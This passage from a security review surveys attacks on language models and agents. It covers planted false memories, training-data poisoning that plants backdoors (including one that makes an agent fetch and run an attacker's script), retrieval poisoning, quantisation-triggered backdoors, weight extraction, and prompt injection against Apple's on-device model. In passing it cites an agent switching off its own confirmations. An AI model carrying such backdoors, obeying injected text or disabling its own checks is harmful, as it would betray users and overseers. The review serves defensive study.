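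*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a stricter form of the broker. Models and tools can only propose changes, and a trusted component commits, rejects, quarantines or postpones each one. It checks every proposal against the permissions in force before the change, so a proposal can't grant itself permission. This check would have stopped Copilot from switching off its own confirmations, unless the old permissions already allowed the edit. Each proposal must also specify the exact version it changes, which prevents an outdated proposal from overwriting newer work.

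He and Yu checked about 2.8 million possible states of a simplified model of the design and found no violation of its rules. The check is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it didn't test the design against attackers. He and Yu acknowledge that the policy behind the rules may still approve a false memory.

Two related designs work inside the memory system. *MemTX* (2026) uses settings that the agent can't change to control how strict its checks are. *MemTxn* (2026) keeps old versions of each memory so that the system can restore them.

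### The closest test so far

*ZoneClaw*, from October 2026, tested a separate route for updates on OpenClaw. Its researchers divided the agent's memory into a fixed policy written by the user, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone. They also divided the agent into four roles:

- The Observer reads outside content and records claims from it, with their sources, in the untrusted zone. It can't take any outside action, such as sending an email.
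- The Gatekeeper compares these claims with the policy and the trusted zone. It is the only role that can move a claim into the trusted zone.
- The Planner breaks the user's request into steps, using only the policy and the trusted zone.
- The Executor carries out the steps, with the same restriction.

The agent can therefore remember a false claim without acting on it. For example, a rule to copy a stranger into certain emails could stay in the untrusted zone for months without affecting any email.

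The researchers planted false claims in emails, chat posts, a forum and an online marketplace, then gave the agent a normal task in a new session. Across four models, successful attacks fell from 372 of 480 to 6, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458 runs. None of the six successes involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5. The agent took longer to finish because the roles work one after another.

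In a separate test, the Gatekeeper accepted three harmless facts in all 30 runs that contained them and rejected a hostile instruction in all 30 runs that contained one, so it does not simply refuse everything. Without the comparison with trusted memory, hostile claims entered the trusted zone in 46 of 60 runs, although only five of those attacks succeeded.

The researchers also tried two attacks designed to get past this defence. One supplied fake evidence of approval, and the other split the hostile instruction into pieces that looked harmless. Both failed in all 15 of their runs. This is encouraging, but it covers one scenario on one model, and the attacker did not repeatedly tune the wording. Such tuning had got many false memories past Kimi's rules on what to save. The Gatekeeper is also a language model, so a better-worded claim might get past it.

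ZoneClaw's zones also depend on the instructions and tools given to each role, because the operating system does not enforce them. The test assumes the attacker can only plant outside content. A script hidden in a malicious skill might be able to edit the trusted files without going through the Gatekeeper.

Linux does this part well in Chen and colleagues' tests. A stronger design would put the trusted files under a separate account, use AppArmor or Landlock to stop every other program from changing them, and have the Gatekeeper control what goes in. A script like MemoryTrap's could then not rewrite the agent's instructions, even if it ran with all the developer's ordinary rights. The developer could also no longer edit an instruction file directly in a text editor, and would have to go through the approved route.

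## Poisoning the training data compared with altering a running agent

Locking an agent's files doesn't protect against a hidden behaviour that was already in the model's weights when the owner installed it. An attacker can put one there through data poisoning, which means planting hostile examples in the text a model learns from. Developers train models on huge amounts of public web text, so an attacker may only have to publish the examples online and wait. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

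### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of their data is more text than an outsider could easily plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

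They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the smallest was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

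To test for this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They compared the results' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share. The researchers tested only three document counts, so the exact threshold could still vary with model size. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model's output began to degrade after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest models' output after roughly 100 to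 125.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

Gibberish is easy to measure but does limited harm. Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce faulty code or bypass safety training, and that nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for these backdoors or for larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The pretraining experiments also left out the later training that commercial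 models go through, which might weaken a backdoor. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly reduced the effect.

### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that works through a command line. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker could rewrite that script at any time, the attack could change long after training.

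The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type in an ordinary request. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model produced the hostile command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. A rare string hidden in text that the agent read worked for only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

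How well the poisoned documents worked depended mostly on how they were written. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant gave the hostile command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a fake note about a software update. With the file-path trigger, the prose version reached 92.7% and the conversations only 3.2%. This is a problem for developers who filter training data, because such prose is harder to spot than a fake conversation.

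However, 0.1% of the training text amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. These were single runs, so the figures are rough. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. A similar amount of poison therefore produced gibberish reliably in one study but a hostile command only rarely in the other. The extra clean training may explain part of the difference, but we can't assume without further evidence that 250 documents are enough to control an agent's actions. Hu and colleagues didn't try the file-path trigger with fewer documents, and it might need far less poison.

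Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 13.1% on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. But all three were trained on the same amount of text, so these results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

### Getting the documents into the training data

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to get it past the developer's collection and filtering first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments left on public websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software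 extracted the text from a page, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. The chance of one attempt succeeding on a random page was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not contain enough text for the attack to work. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

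Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned data that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a model about eleven times larger kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two groups planted different behaviours and used different later training, so it is unclear whether larger models are generally easier to poison.

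### Poisoning the documents a model searches

An attacker can also influence a model's answers without changing its weights. Many assistants search a collection of documents, such as a company handbook, and add the best matches to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants hostile documents in the collection.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) measured how few documents an attacker needs to plant. For each target question, the researchers chose a false answer and added five texts to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The model gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions. A later attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one planted text per question.

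As in the 250-document experiment, a tiny share of the data was enough, but for a different reason. A search returns only the few texts closest to the question, so the millions of others never reach the model. A planted text has to outrank only the genuine texts on the same subject. However, the attacker needs separate texts for each target question. At five per question, changing the answers to 1,000 questions would take 5,000 texts, whereas a backdoor in the weights can work on any request that contains the trigger.

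*PoisonedRAG* found that rephrasing and filtering out text with unusual perplexity gave insufficient protection. But once someone identifies the planted texts, deleting them stops the search from returning them, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

### Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

People who run a model on a laptop or phone usually quantise it first, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes up less space. This rounds the weights. In a simplified example, 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. Many slightly different models therefore turn into the same quantised model, and an attacker can publish one that behaves well until someone quantises it:

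1. The attacker trains a model to behave badly.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out how far it can move without changing its rounded value.
3. The attacker trains the model again within these limits until the bad behaviour disappears.
4. Someone downloads the model, checks it and quantises it. The rounding brings back the bad behaviour.

This differs from ordinary data poisoning because the attacker trains and publishes the whole model instead of slipping text into someone else's training data. The attack works only if the victim chooses that model, but the attacker fully controls what it learns.

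*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) demonstrated the idea on classifiers, using two standard tools for preparing models for phones. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to language models in GGUF, a family of formats used by Ollama and llama.cpp. GGUF's most common methods choose the rounding for a whole block of weights at once, so an attacker can't calculate exact limits for each weight. The researchers instead let most weights move only towards their rounded values, which usually left the quantised model unchanged.

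In tests of three models in nine GGUF formats, the reported gaps between the quantised and full-precision versions were 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content the attacker chose and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Quantisation triggered the behaviour, so users didn't have to type anything unusual. The person who shares the malicious file may not know it is malicious, because volunteers often quantise popular models and share the results.

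*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) applies the method to models that call tools. At first, the changes left the model unable to write valid tool calls. The researchers fixed this by not altering the layers most responsible for formatting the calls. None of the test inputs containing the trigger produced a hostile call at full precision, but 76–100% did after quantisation, depending on the model and task.

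Those figures are for whichever of three quantisation formats worked best in each case. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an outside attacker doesn't know which format a victim will use and can only aim for the common ones. A newer attack, in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), is designed to work without this knowledge. The attacker supplies only an adapter, a small add-on to a model the victim already trusts.

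The obvious precaution is to test the quantised version that will run. This should expose the kind of attack Egashira and colleagues built, if the tests cover the bad behaviour. It may miss Liu and Yan's attack, which also needs a trigger in the input. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that defenders can recover triggers from a poisoned model under realistic conditions, but left open whether this works for triggers that can't be described in a few tokens.

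### The four attacks side by side

The fourth way to change an agent's behaviour is to alter the model's weights directly, after training. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models stored on phones, describes how someone who can reach the model file could change its weights so that an app misbehaves on normal inputs. The table compares this attack with the other three in their usual forms.

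| | Data poisoning | Retrieval poisoning | Memory poisoning | Direct weight tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get text into the training data, such as a public website | A way to add text to the collection | Content the agent will read, or an account on an agent with shared memory | Write access to the stored or loaded weights |
| Time of attack | Before or during training | Any time before the question | While the agent is in use, before the session it affects | After training, often on the user's device |
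| Who is affected | Anyone using the model when the trigger appears | Anyone whose question retrieves the planted text | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Users of the altered copy |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model is in use, though more training may weaken it | Until someone removes the text | Until someone deletes the note and its copies, or they expire | Until someone restores the original weights |
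| How it is found | Screening the training data, or searching the model for triggers | Tracing a wrong answer to the text behind it | Reviewing saved notes, or tracing an action to one | Comparing the weights with the developer's originals |
| How it is removed | Retraining on clean data, or switching to a clean model | Deleting the text | Deleting the notes, or restoring a clean backup | Reinstalling a clean copy |

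Checking a file against the developer's hash can detect tampering on the user's device, but it can't detect data poisoning, because the developer's own file already contains the backdoor. It also can't detect a quantisation backdoor if the attacker published the original file, because a matching hash shows only that the user has an exact copy of that file.

An attacker who wants to redirect one firm's payments has little reason to poison training data. The developer may not train a new model for months, its filters may discard the poisoned text, and the attacker can't easily test the result beforehand. To poison the agent's memory instead, the attacker can send an email today and another next week. Data poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants to reach many users and can wait.

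Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the agent does, for example by running it in a sandbox, allowing only listed commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls don't depend on finding the poison, so they can help against all four attacks. They work best when the harmful action is clearly unusual, such as running a script from an unknown server.

### When poisoned memories become training data

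The four attacks can overlap. The rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study needs poisoned training data and, later, a web page or message containing the trigger. A single false web page could also mislead an assistant that finds it in a search, enter the assistant's memory and eventually become part of another model's training data.

An attack on memory can reach the weights more directly when a developer fine-tunes a model on records of its own agents' work. Suppose an email plants a false rule in an agent's memory, telling it where to send exported files. The agent follows the rule for several weeks, and its logs show tasks completed without errors. If the developer selects successful tasks as training examples, the model may learn the rule. Deleting the original memory would then not be enough, because the rule would also be in the new weights, which every user of the updated model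 would share.

Researchers have demonstrated both halves of this path separately. The studies of false memories show that hostile text can enter an agent's memory and change its later actions, but the researchers didn't train a model on the resulting logs. Souly and colleagues show that poisoned examples can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, but they prepared those examples themselves. Together, these experiments make a good argument that the full path could work, but they don't demonstrate it.

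The fine-tuning result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on good logs to dilute a few bad ones, since a hundredfold increase in clean data barely weakened the backdoor. Yang and colleagues found that agents copy hostile text as they act on it, so one planted note could produce many similar examples. However, Souly and colleagues' examples all taught the same response to the same trigger, and real logs would be more varied. A developer might also remove names and addresses before training, which could destroy the false rule.

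A developer could reduce the risk by recording which memories influenced each task and leaving out tasks that relied on unverified outside content. This would also discard useful examples, since much of an agent's work involves reading what other people have written. Keeping the weights from before each round of fine-tuning takes fewer resources and discards no examples. If a poisoned log turns up later, the developer can return to the older weights and repeat the training without it.

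## Running the model on the user's device: Apple Intelligence and the protection of weights

Data poisoning changes a model's weights before anyone downloads them. Once a developer installs the finished model on phones and laptops, anyone who owns one of these devices can try to copy the weights, or test attacks on the model without the developer noticing. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, includes a model that runs on the device. Apple seems to have protected the weights, but researchers still steered the model with crafted text.

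### Why models move to devices, and what moves with them

A model on the phone can answer without sending the user's text to a server. Huang and colleagues, in their survey of attacks on phone models, add that it works offline and replies sooner because there is no network delay. The developer also saves money because the user's hardware does the computing (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *TZ-LLM*, 2026).

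The model has to be small to fit. A model with 3 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

3,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 12,000,000,000 bits = 1.5 GB

At 16 bits per weight, the same model would need 6 GB. A model with 7 billion weights needs more than 14 GB at 16 bits, more memory than most flagship phones can give an app, according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), so developers quantise models for phones. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion weights at 4 bits, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

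Apple compresses its on-device model further, storing about 3 billion weights at 2 bits each (Apple, 2025), which comes to about 0.75 GB. The real file is somewhat larger because Apple stores the table that turns tokens into numbers at 4 bits and adds small adapters to recover lost quality. A 2-bit weight can take only four values before scaling, so Apple simulates the rounding during training to let the model adjust.

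In 2026, Apple introduced a second on-device model, which has 20 billion weights but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The device still has to store all 20 billion, which would take 5 GB at 2 bits each.

Files of this size are easy to copy. A 1.5 GB file fits on a memory stick, and a 100 Mbps connection transfers it in two minutes. A phone model usually comes as a package with the weights, the network structure and the vocabulary, so someone who copies it may have everything needed to run the model elsewhere. On Apple's devices, the filters that block harmful requests and replies also run on the device, so an attacker can study the defences as well as the model.

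### Cloud and device compared

The table compares a model that runs only on the provider's servers with one that runs only on the user's device.

| | Cloud model | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | An outsider has to break into the provider's servers, or train an imitation on the model's answers | Every device holds a copy, and its owner can try to extract it |
| Private testing | The provider sees each query and can limit or close the account | The owner can make as many attempts as the hardware allows |
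| Central monitoring | The provider can spot the same attack across many users | The developer learns little unless the device sends reports |
| Speed of repair | A change on the servers can reach everyone at once | Each device has to install an update |
| Exposure of local data | The user's text leaves the device, so a breach at the provider could expose it | The text can stay on the device, but malware there may be able to read it |

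The difference in private testing is real but easy to exaggerate. In June 2025, the security firm CyCraft tested Apple's model on a MacBook with a pre-release version of macOS. CyCraft's *A First Look* describes 2,280 prompts that asked for content the model should refuse, 196 that tried to override the app's instructions and 300 that tried to reveal them. The firm then had another model repeatedly rewrite 50 harmful requests in response to the Apple model's replies. In 13 of these 50 runs, Apple's model eventually gave technical details that an attacker might find useful.

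CyCraft also tested GPT-4.1-nano, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, so an attacker can send a few thousand prompts without a local model. A local model is more useful for long automated searches, because extra queries cost almost nothing and nobody can close the attacker's account. Attackers have the same freedom with any open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), even if the target app runs that model in the cloud.

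Central monitoring reduces users' privacy. A cloud provider can notice that a thousand people have received the same hostile email only if it can see what their assistants read. If devices sent their requests to the developer for inspection, users would lose much of the privacy that led them to prefer a local model.

### How researchers steered Apple's model

Apps can use Apple's on-device model only through an interface in the operating system. Researchers at RSAC, which runs the RSAC security conference, examined this arrangement from the outside. Their *Rotten Apples* describes two filters, one that checks each request before the model receives it and one that checks the reply. If either finds unsafe content, the request fails and the app gets no answer.

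As far as the researchers could tell, neither apps nor users could read the weights in usable form or send the model a request that bypassed the filters. The researchers based this conclusion on how apps use the model and don't describe a serious attempt to extract the weights. Someone with full control of the operating system might get further.

The attack didn't need the weights. The researchers imagined an app that uses Apple's model to process emails, web pages or PDF files, and an attacker who controls part of that content. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, but the attack had to make the model abandon the app's task for the attacker's and get the harmful text past both filters. The researchers combined two known techniques, one for each problem.

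They built each test from three collections:

- tasks that an app might give the model, such as changing a text to American spelling
- offensive or harmful sentences that the model should never produce
- paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, to stand in for harmless content around the attack

For each test, the researchers drew one item at random from each collection, added the attack and sent the result to the model through Apple's normal interface. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, so the true success rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 83%.

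CyCraft's results look much better for Apple, since the model and its filters blocked 70.4% of the 196 attempts to override instructions. But CyCraft took its attacks from public research collections and put the hostile text in the user's own prompt. RSAC designed its attack to get past Apple's defences and hid the hostile text in content that an app might process. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, and RSAC's is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do at the time.

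CyCraft also tried Apple's advice to put the key words of an app's safety rules in capital letters. The share of blocked attempts rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, a difference of about 11 prompts. CyCraft calls the increase significant, but chance could account for some of it.

### What the 76% measures

RSAC's test shows that an attacker could control what the model wrote. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might have reached health records in the fitness app SmartGym or family videos in the video editor VLLO, but the researchers didn't break into a real app or take anyone's data. The harm depends on which data and functions a developer lets the model use, and on any further checks in the app. An attacker could insert an insult or a false statement in an app that only corrects spelling, and might be able to send a message from an app that has that function.

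According to Apple's technical report, the interface guarantees that each tool call names a real tool and has the right format. This prevents a small model from inventing tools, but it doesn't defend against injection, because a call an attacker wants can have the right format too.

AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* warns that a successful attack could spread across apps and the system at once, because the operating system both runs the model and controls access to it. RSAC's account supports the narrower claim that every app using the model had the same weakness, but that each attack would reach only the data and functions available to the app that read the hostile text. Sharing a model also makes repairs easier, since one system update can protect all the apps that use it.

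### How many people the flaw affected

RSAC estimated that 100,000 to more than 1 million people were already using apps that could expose them to the attack. The researchers counted App Store reviews for the apps that Apple had highlighted in September 2025 as using the on-device model. They estimated downloads by assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review, then kept only the share recent enough to include the Apple Intelligence features.

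Nearly all of the range comes from the assumption about what share of customers write reviews. For example, if the recent versions of these apps had 5,000 reviews in total, there would be 100,000 customers at a review rate of 5% and 1 million at 0.5%. RSAC calls the calculation rough. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out apps that Apple didn't highlight, or too high because many people download an app and stop using it.

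RSAC also estimated that consumers had at least 200 million devices capable of running Apple Intelligence in December 2025. The flaw might eventually have affected that many people if more apps had adopted the model. Even the upper estimate of 1 million users is about 0.5% of that number.

### The repair

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple released the repair 160 days later, on 24 March 2026, in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. A cloud provider can usually change a filter on its servers much faster, but it's unclear how much of the delay was due to the model being on the device, because RSAC doesn't say how long Apple needed to develop the repair. Apple reportedly also changed its own servers in response, according to heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence*.

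People who haven't installed the update still have the old defences. Before the update, RSAC could suggest little beyond avoiding apps that combined the local model with sensitive data, and most users wouldn't know which apps those were.

The strength of the repair is also hard to judge, because Apple hasn't publicly explained what it changed and RSAC doesn't report a success rate for its attack on the updated systems. The update may stop this combination of techniques but not a new one.

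RSAC has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack against real users. This is somewhat reassuring, but the attack would run inside apps on people's own devices, where outside researchers are unlikely to see it.

### Copying weights from app files

Apple's model is part of the operating system, but many apps include their own models. Anyone can download such an app, unpack it and look for the model among its files. Xu and colleagues did this in 2019 with 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had disguised only 39.2% of these models and encrypted 19.2%, so at least two in five had no protection. In a later study of three app stores, 34% to 76% of models were unprotected, depending on the store.

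The model can be easy to find because common AI frameworks use recognisable file endings. Other researchers have extracted models from iPhone apps in the same way. In one of the studies, more than 80 apps shared a single model, so an attacker who copied it from one app could study it and then look for weaknesses in the others.

These figures are several years old and mostly concern small models for tasks such as recognising images. They show that many developers handled their models carelessly at the time, but they aren't an estimate of how many language models attackers can copy from phones today.

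### Copying weights from working memory

Encrypting the model file prevents the simplest kind of copying. But the app must decrypt the weights to use them, which puts a readable copy in the phone's working memory. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that run an app, wait for it to load the model and then copy the decrypted weights from memory. This is practical on a phone the attacker owns and has modified. On someone else's phone, the attacker would first have to get past the operating system's separation between apps.

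Nayan and colleagues illustrate the contest with a medical app that diagnoses skin cancer, among other conditions. A determined attacker might go through these stages:

1. The attacker unpacks the app to look for the model, but the developer has encrypted the file.
2. The attacker runs the app and searches its memory, but the developer runs the model in protected hardware.
3. The attacker observes the data passing between the protected hardware and the rest of the phone, but the developer has randomised it.
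4. The attacker sends the model many inputs and trains an imitation on its answers, but the developer makes some of the answers misleading.

The fourth method needs no access to the weights, so it also works against cloud models. A cloud provider is more likely to notice the large number of queries, whereas the owner of a phone can collect answers for weeks.

Attackers can also infer a model's structure from the phone's power use or from traces the model leaves in the processor's cache. These methods are harder to carry out, and the structure alone is less useful to an attacker than the weights.

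Published success rates may not reliably show what attackers can do in practice. Nayan and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier attacks and defences and found that some projects had no public code or no longer ran. Others performed worse on models from real apps than their papers had reported.

### Software defences and their limits

Developers can make a copied model harder to understand or use. Huang and colleagues collected results for several such defences:

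| Defence | What it does | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renames and rearranges the parts of the stored model | Similarity to the original structure falls to 0.67 | About 20% more memory, and an app up to 59.8 MB larger |
| DynaMO | Changes the weights so that they are correct only when certain operations run together | Extraction of weights falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
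| MMGuard | Makes the model work only with a key from its own app | Stolen copies become unusable without the key | Start-up takes 449 ms longer on average |
| THEMIS | Adds a hidden mark that lets the developer prove ownership | Works for the models in 327 of 403 apps | Accuracy may fall by up to 12.76% |

The first two defences share a basic weakness. The disguised model still has to produce the right answers on the user's phone, so the software must undo or cancel the disguise, and someone who watches closely enough can learn how. MMGuard has a similar problem because the phone's owner may be able to alter the code on the phone that checks the key. THEMIS doesn't prevent copying, but it may help a developer in a dispute with a company that uses a stolen model.

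### Trusted execution environments

A stronger option is to keep the weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose memory the phone's ordinary software can't read. TrustZone, the version built into many phones with Arm processors, divides the processor's work into a secure state and an ordinary one. Apps and the main operating system run in the ordinary state, and the hardware blocks them from reading memory reserved for the secure state, even if an attacker controls the whole operating system.

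A developer can encrypt the model and allow only a program in the secure state to decrypt it. But designers intended these environments for small tasks, such as handling keys. A language model needs gigabytes of memory, which the rest of the phone could not use while the secure state held it. The chips that speed up AI calculations also normally belong to the ordinary side of the phone.

Many researchers therefore proposed a compromise called partitioning. Only a small, sensitive part of the calculation runs in the secure state. The rest runs on an ordinary graphics processor, which gets a disguised version of the weights so that the real ones never appear in ordinary memory. The secure part then corrects the results so that the user sees the right answer.

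### How attackers can undo the disguise

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that this compromise had a serious flaw. A model's weights form long lists of numbers called vectors, which can be pictured as arrows, each with a length and a direction. The quick disguises they studied left the directions too similar to those of the original weights.

This matters more because the attacker often has something to compare the arrows with. Many private models are public ones that a company has trained a little further on its own data. The extra training usually changes each arrow only slightly, so the public model is a good approximation of the private one.

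As a simplified example with two numbers per vector, suppose a public model contains the vector (3, 4), and further training changes it to (3.1, 3.9) in the private model. The disguise multiplies the private vector by a secret number, 2, and shuffles it among many others. The attacker sees (6.2, 7.8) somewhere in the shuffled list.

The disguised vector points at about 51.5° and the public one at about 53.1°. If no other vector is as close, the attacker can match the two. The public vector has a length of 5 and the disguised one about 9.96, so the attacker estimates the secret number as 9.96 / 5, or about 1.99. Dividing the disguised vector by this number gives roughly (3.11, 3.91), which is very close to the private weights.

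Wang, Dong and colleagues tested their attack, ArrowMatch, on four language models and five disguises. It recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy, and the disguised models were about as exposed as unprotected ones.

To carry out the attack, the attacker must be able to read the disguised weights in ordinary memory, which is realistic if they own the phone, and must have the public model that the private one was adapted from. The attack should therefore be much less effective against a company that trained its model from scratch and never published an early version. But small companies can rarely afford to do this, and they are the most likely to adapt a public model.

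The researchers designed a better disguise, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions of the vectors. They report that it resists ArrowMatch 6.5 times better than the best earlier method. In their tests on an Intel processor, it had 2.83 times less overhead than protecting the whole model in the secure environment. This is promising against a known attack, but the designers of the earlier disguises also believed them to be adequate.

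### The cost of protecting the whole model

Putting the entire model in the secure environment avoids the need for a disguise. Wang, Shi and colleagues first measured how slow this was without any special design. On their test board, a model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each took 11.6 seconds to start. Clearing enough memory took about 4.2 seconds, because TrustZone can protect only continuous blocks, and reading the file took another 4.1 seconds. The model then took more than two and a half minutes to process a 512-token request because it couldn't use the AI chip.

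The TZ-LLM system starts calculating with a model's first layers while it is still loading and decrypting the later ones, which is possible because a model uses its weights in a fixed order. It also lets the secure and ordinary sides of the phone take turns using the AI chip. Most of the complicated control software stays on the ordinary side, and only about 1,000 lines of code for running jobs on the chip move into the secure environment. Keeping this code short matters because a flaw in it could expose the weights.

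The researchers tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on conversations, summaries and tasks in phone apps. The first token of a reply took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear than when the same models ran unprotected, and the rest of the reply came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. If the first token normally took 4 seconds, the protection would add 0.2 to 1.1 seconds.

That comparison assumes that the unprotected model also has to load its weights for each request. If the phone kept the unprotected model in memory, its advantage would be much bigger. In that case, the researchers put TZ-LLM's extra waiting time at 2.5 to 3.7 times for short conversations, but only 8.1% to 21.2% for longer requests. Loading the weights for each request is the fairer assumption for large models, because few phones can set aside 8 GB permanently. Keeping the weights in memory is more realistic for a compressed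 model of under 1 GB, so the second set of figures may be closer to what users would notice.

Other programs also ran up to 6.7% slower while the protected model was processing a request. The researchers used an Orange Pi development board with 16 GB of memory, so results on ordinary phones could differ.

TZ-LLM protects the weights even if an attacker controls the phone's operating system. The researchers excluded physical attacks on the memory chips and attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar traces. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls the operating system can see how large each part of the model is and how long its calculations take, which may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

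Huang and colleagues point out that no widely adopted system for running models securely works across all the different chips, model formats and AI frameworks that phones use, so developers can't simply turn this protection on.

Protecting the weights this way does little for the person using the phone. It keeps the developer's weights secret from the phone's owner and from malware, but the model still reads whatever the app gives it. RSAC's attack would work just as well on a model inside a perfect trusted execution environment, because the hostile text and the harmful reply pass through the model's normal input and output.

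### Whether local models widen the attack surface

Putting a model on millions of devices gives more people a chance to copy it. The developer usually installs the same weights on every device, so one successful copy can be enough. A thief can buy a phone and work on that, without access to anyone else's device. This is a serious disadvantage of local processing for a company that has spent millions of dollars on a private model.

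The argument is weaker for harm to users. An attacker who changes the model on their own phone doesn't change it on anyone else's. To affect a victim, the attacker would have to get [an altered model](#) onto the victim's device or send that device hostile input.

 A phone model that comes inside the operating system is harder to replace than one in an ordinary app's files, though neither is impossible.

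Copying a model can still make attacks on other people easier. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public models on which 53 Android apps had based their own, used them to prepare misleading inputs, and fooled 38 of the apps. The attacker could do all the preparation in private but then had to get the inputs into a victim's app, and the user of an app that analyses photographs normally decides where to point the camera. Huang and colleagues therefore consider control over a victim's inputs a strong and often unrealistic assumption.

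That reasoning suits image models better than language models. An assistant that summarises emails reads messages from strangers, so an attacker needs only the victim's email address to reach it. Most of the research in the survey concerns image recognition, and Huang and colleagues say that the security of local language models needs separate study. The older work may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could copy a well-protected language model. It may also understate how easily an attacker could send hostile text to the model.

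Copying isn't a threat to open-weight models. Meta released small versions of Llama 3.2 for phones and similar devices, and anyone can download them. An app that uses one has no secret weights unless its developer has trained the model further. Its users still need protection against hostile input and altered files.

Local processing also removes some risks. The user's text doesn't have to cross a network or sit on a provider's server, where an intruder could read it along with everyone else's. Keeping an agent's memory on one person's phone rules out shared-memory attacks such as MEXTRA and MINJA. Malware on the phone could still read that person's records, but an attacker would have to infect each phone separately to read other people's.

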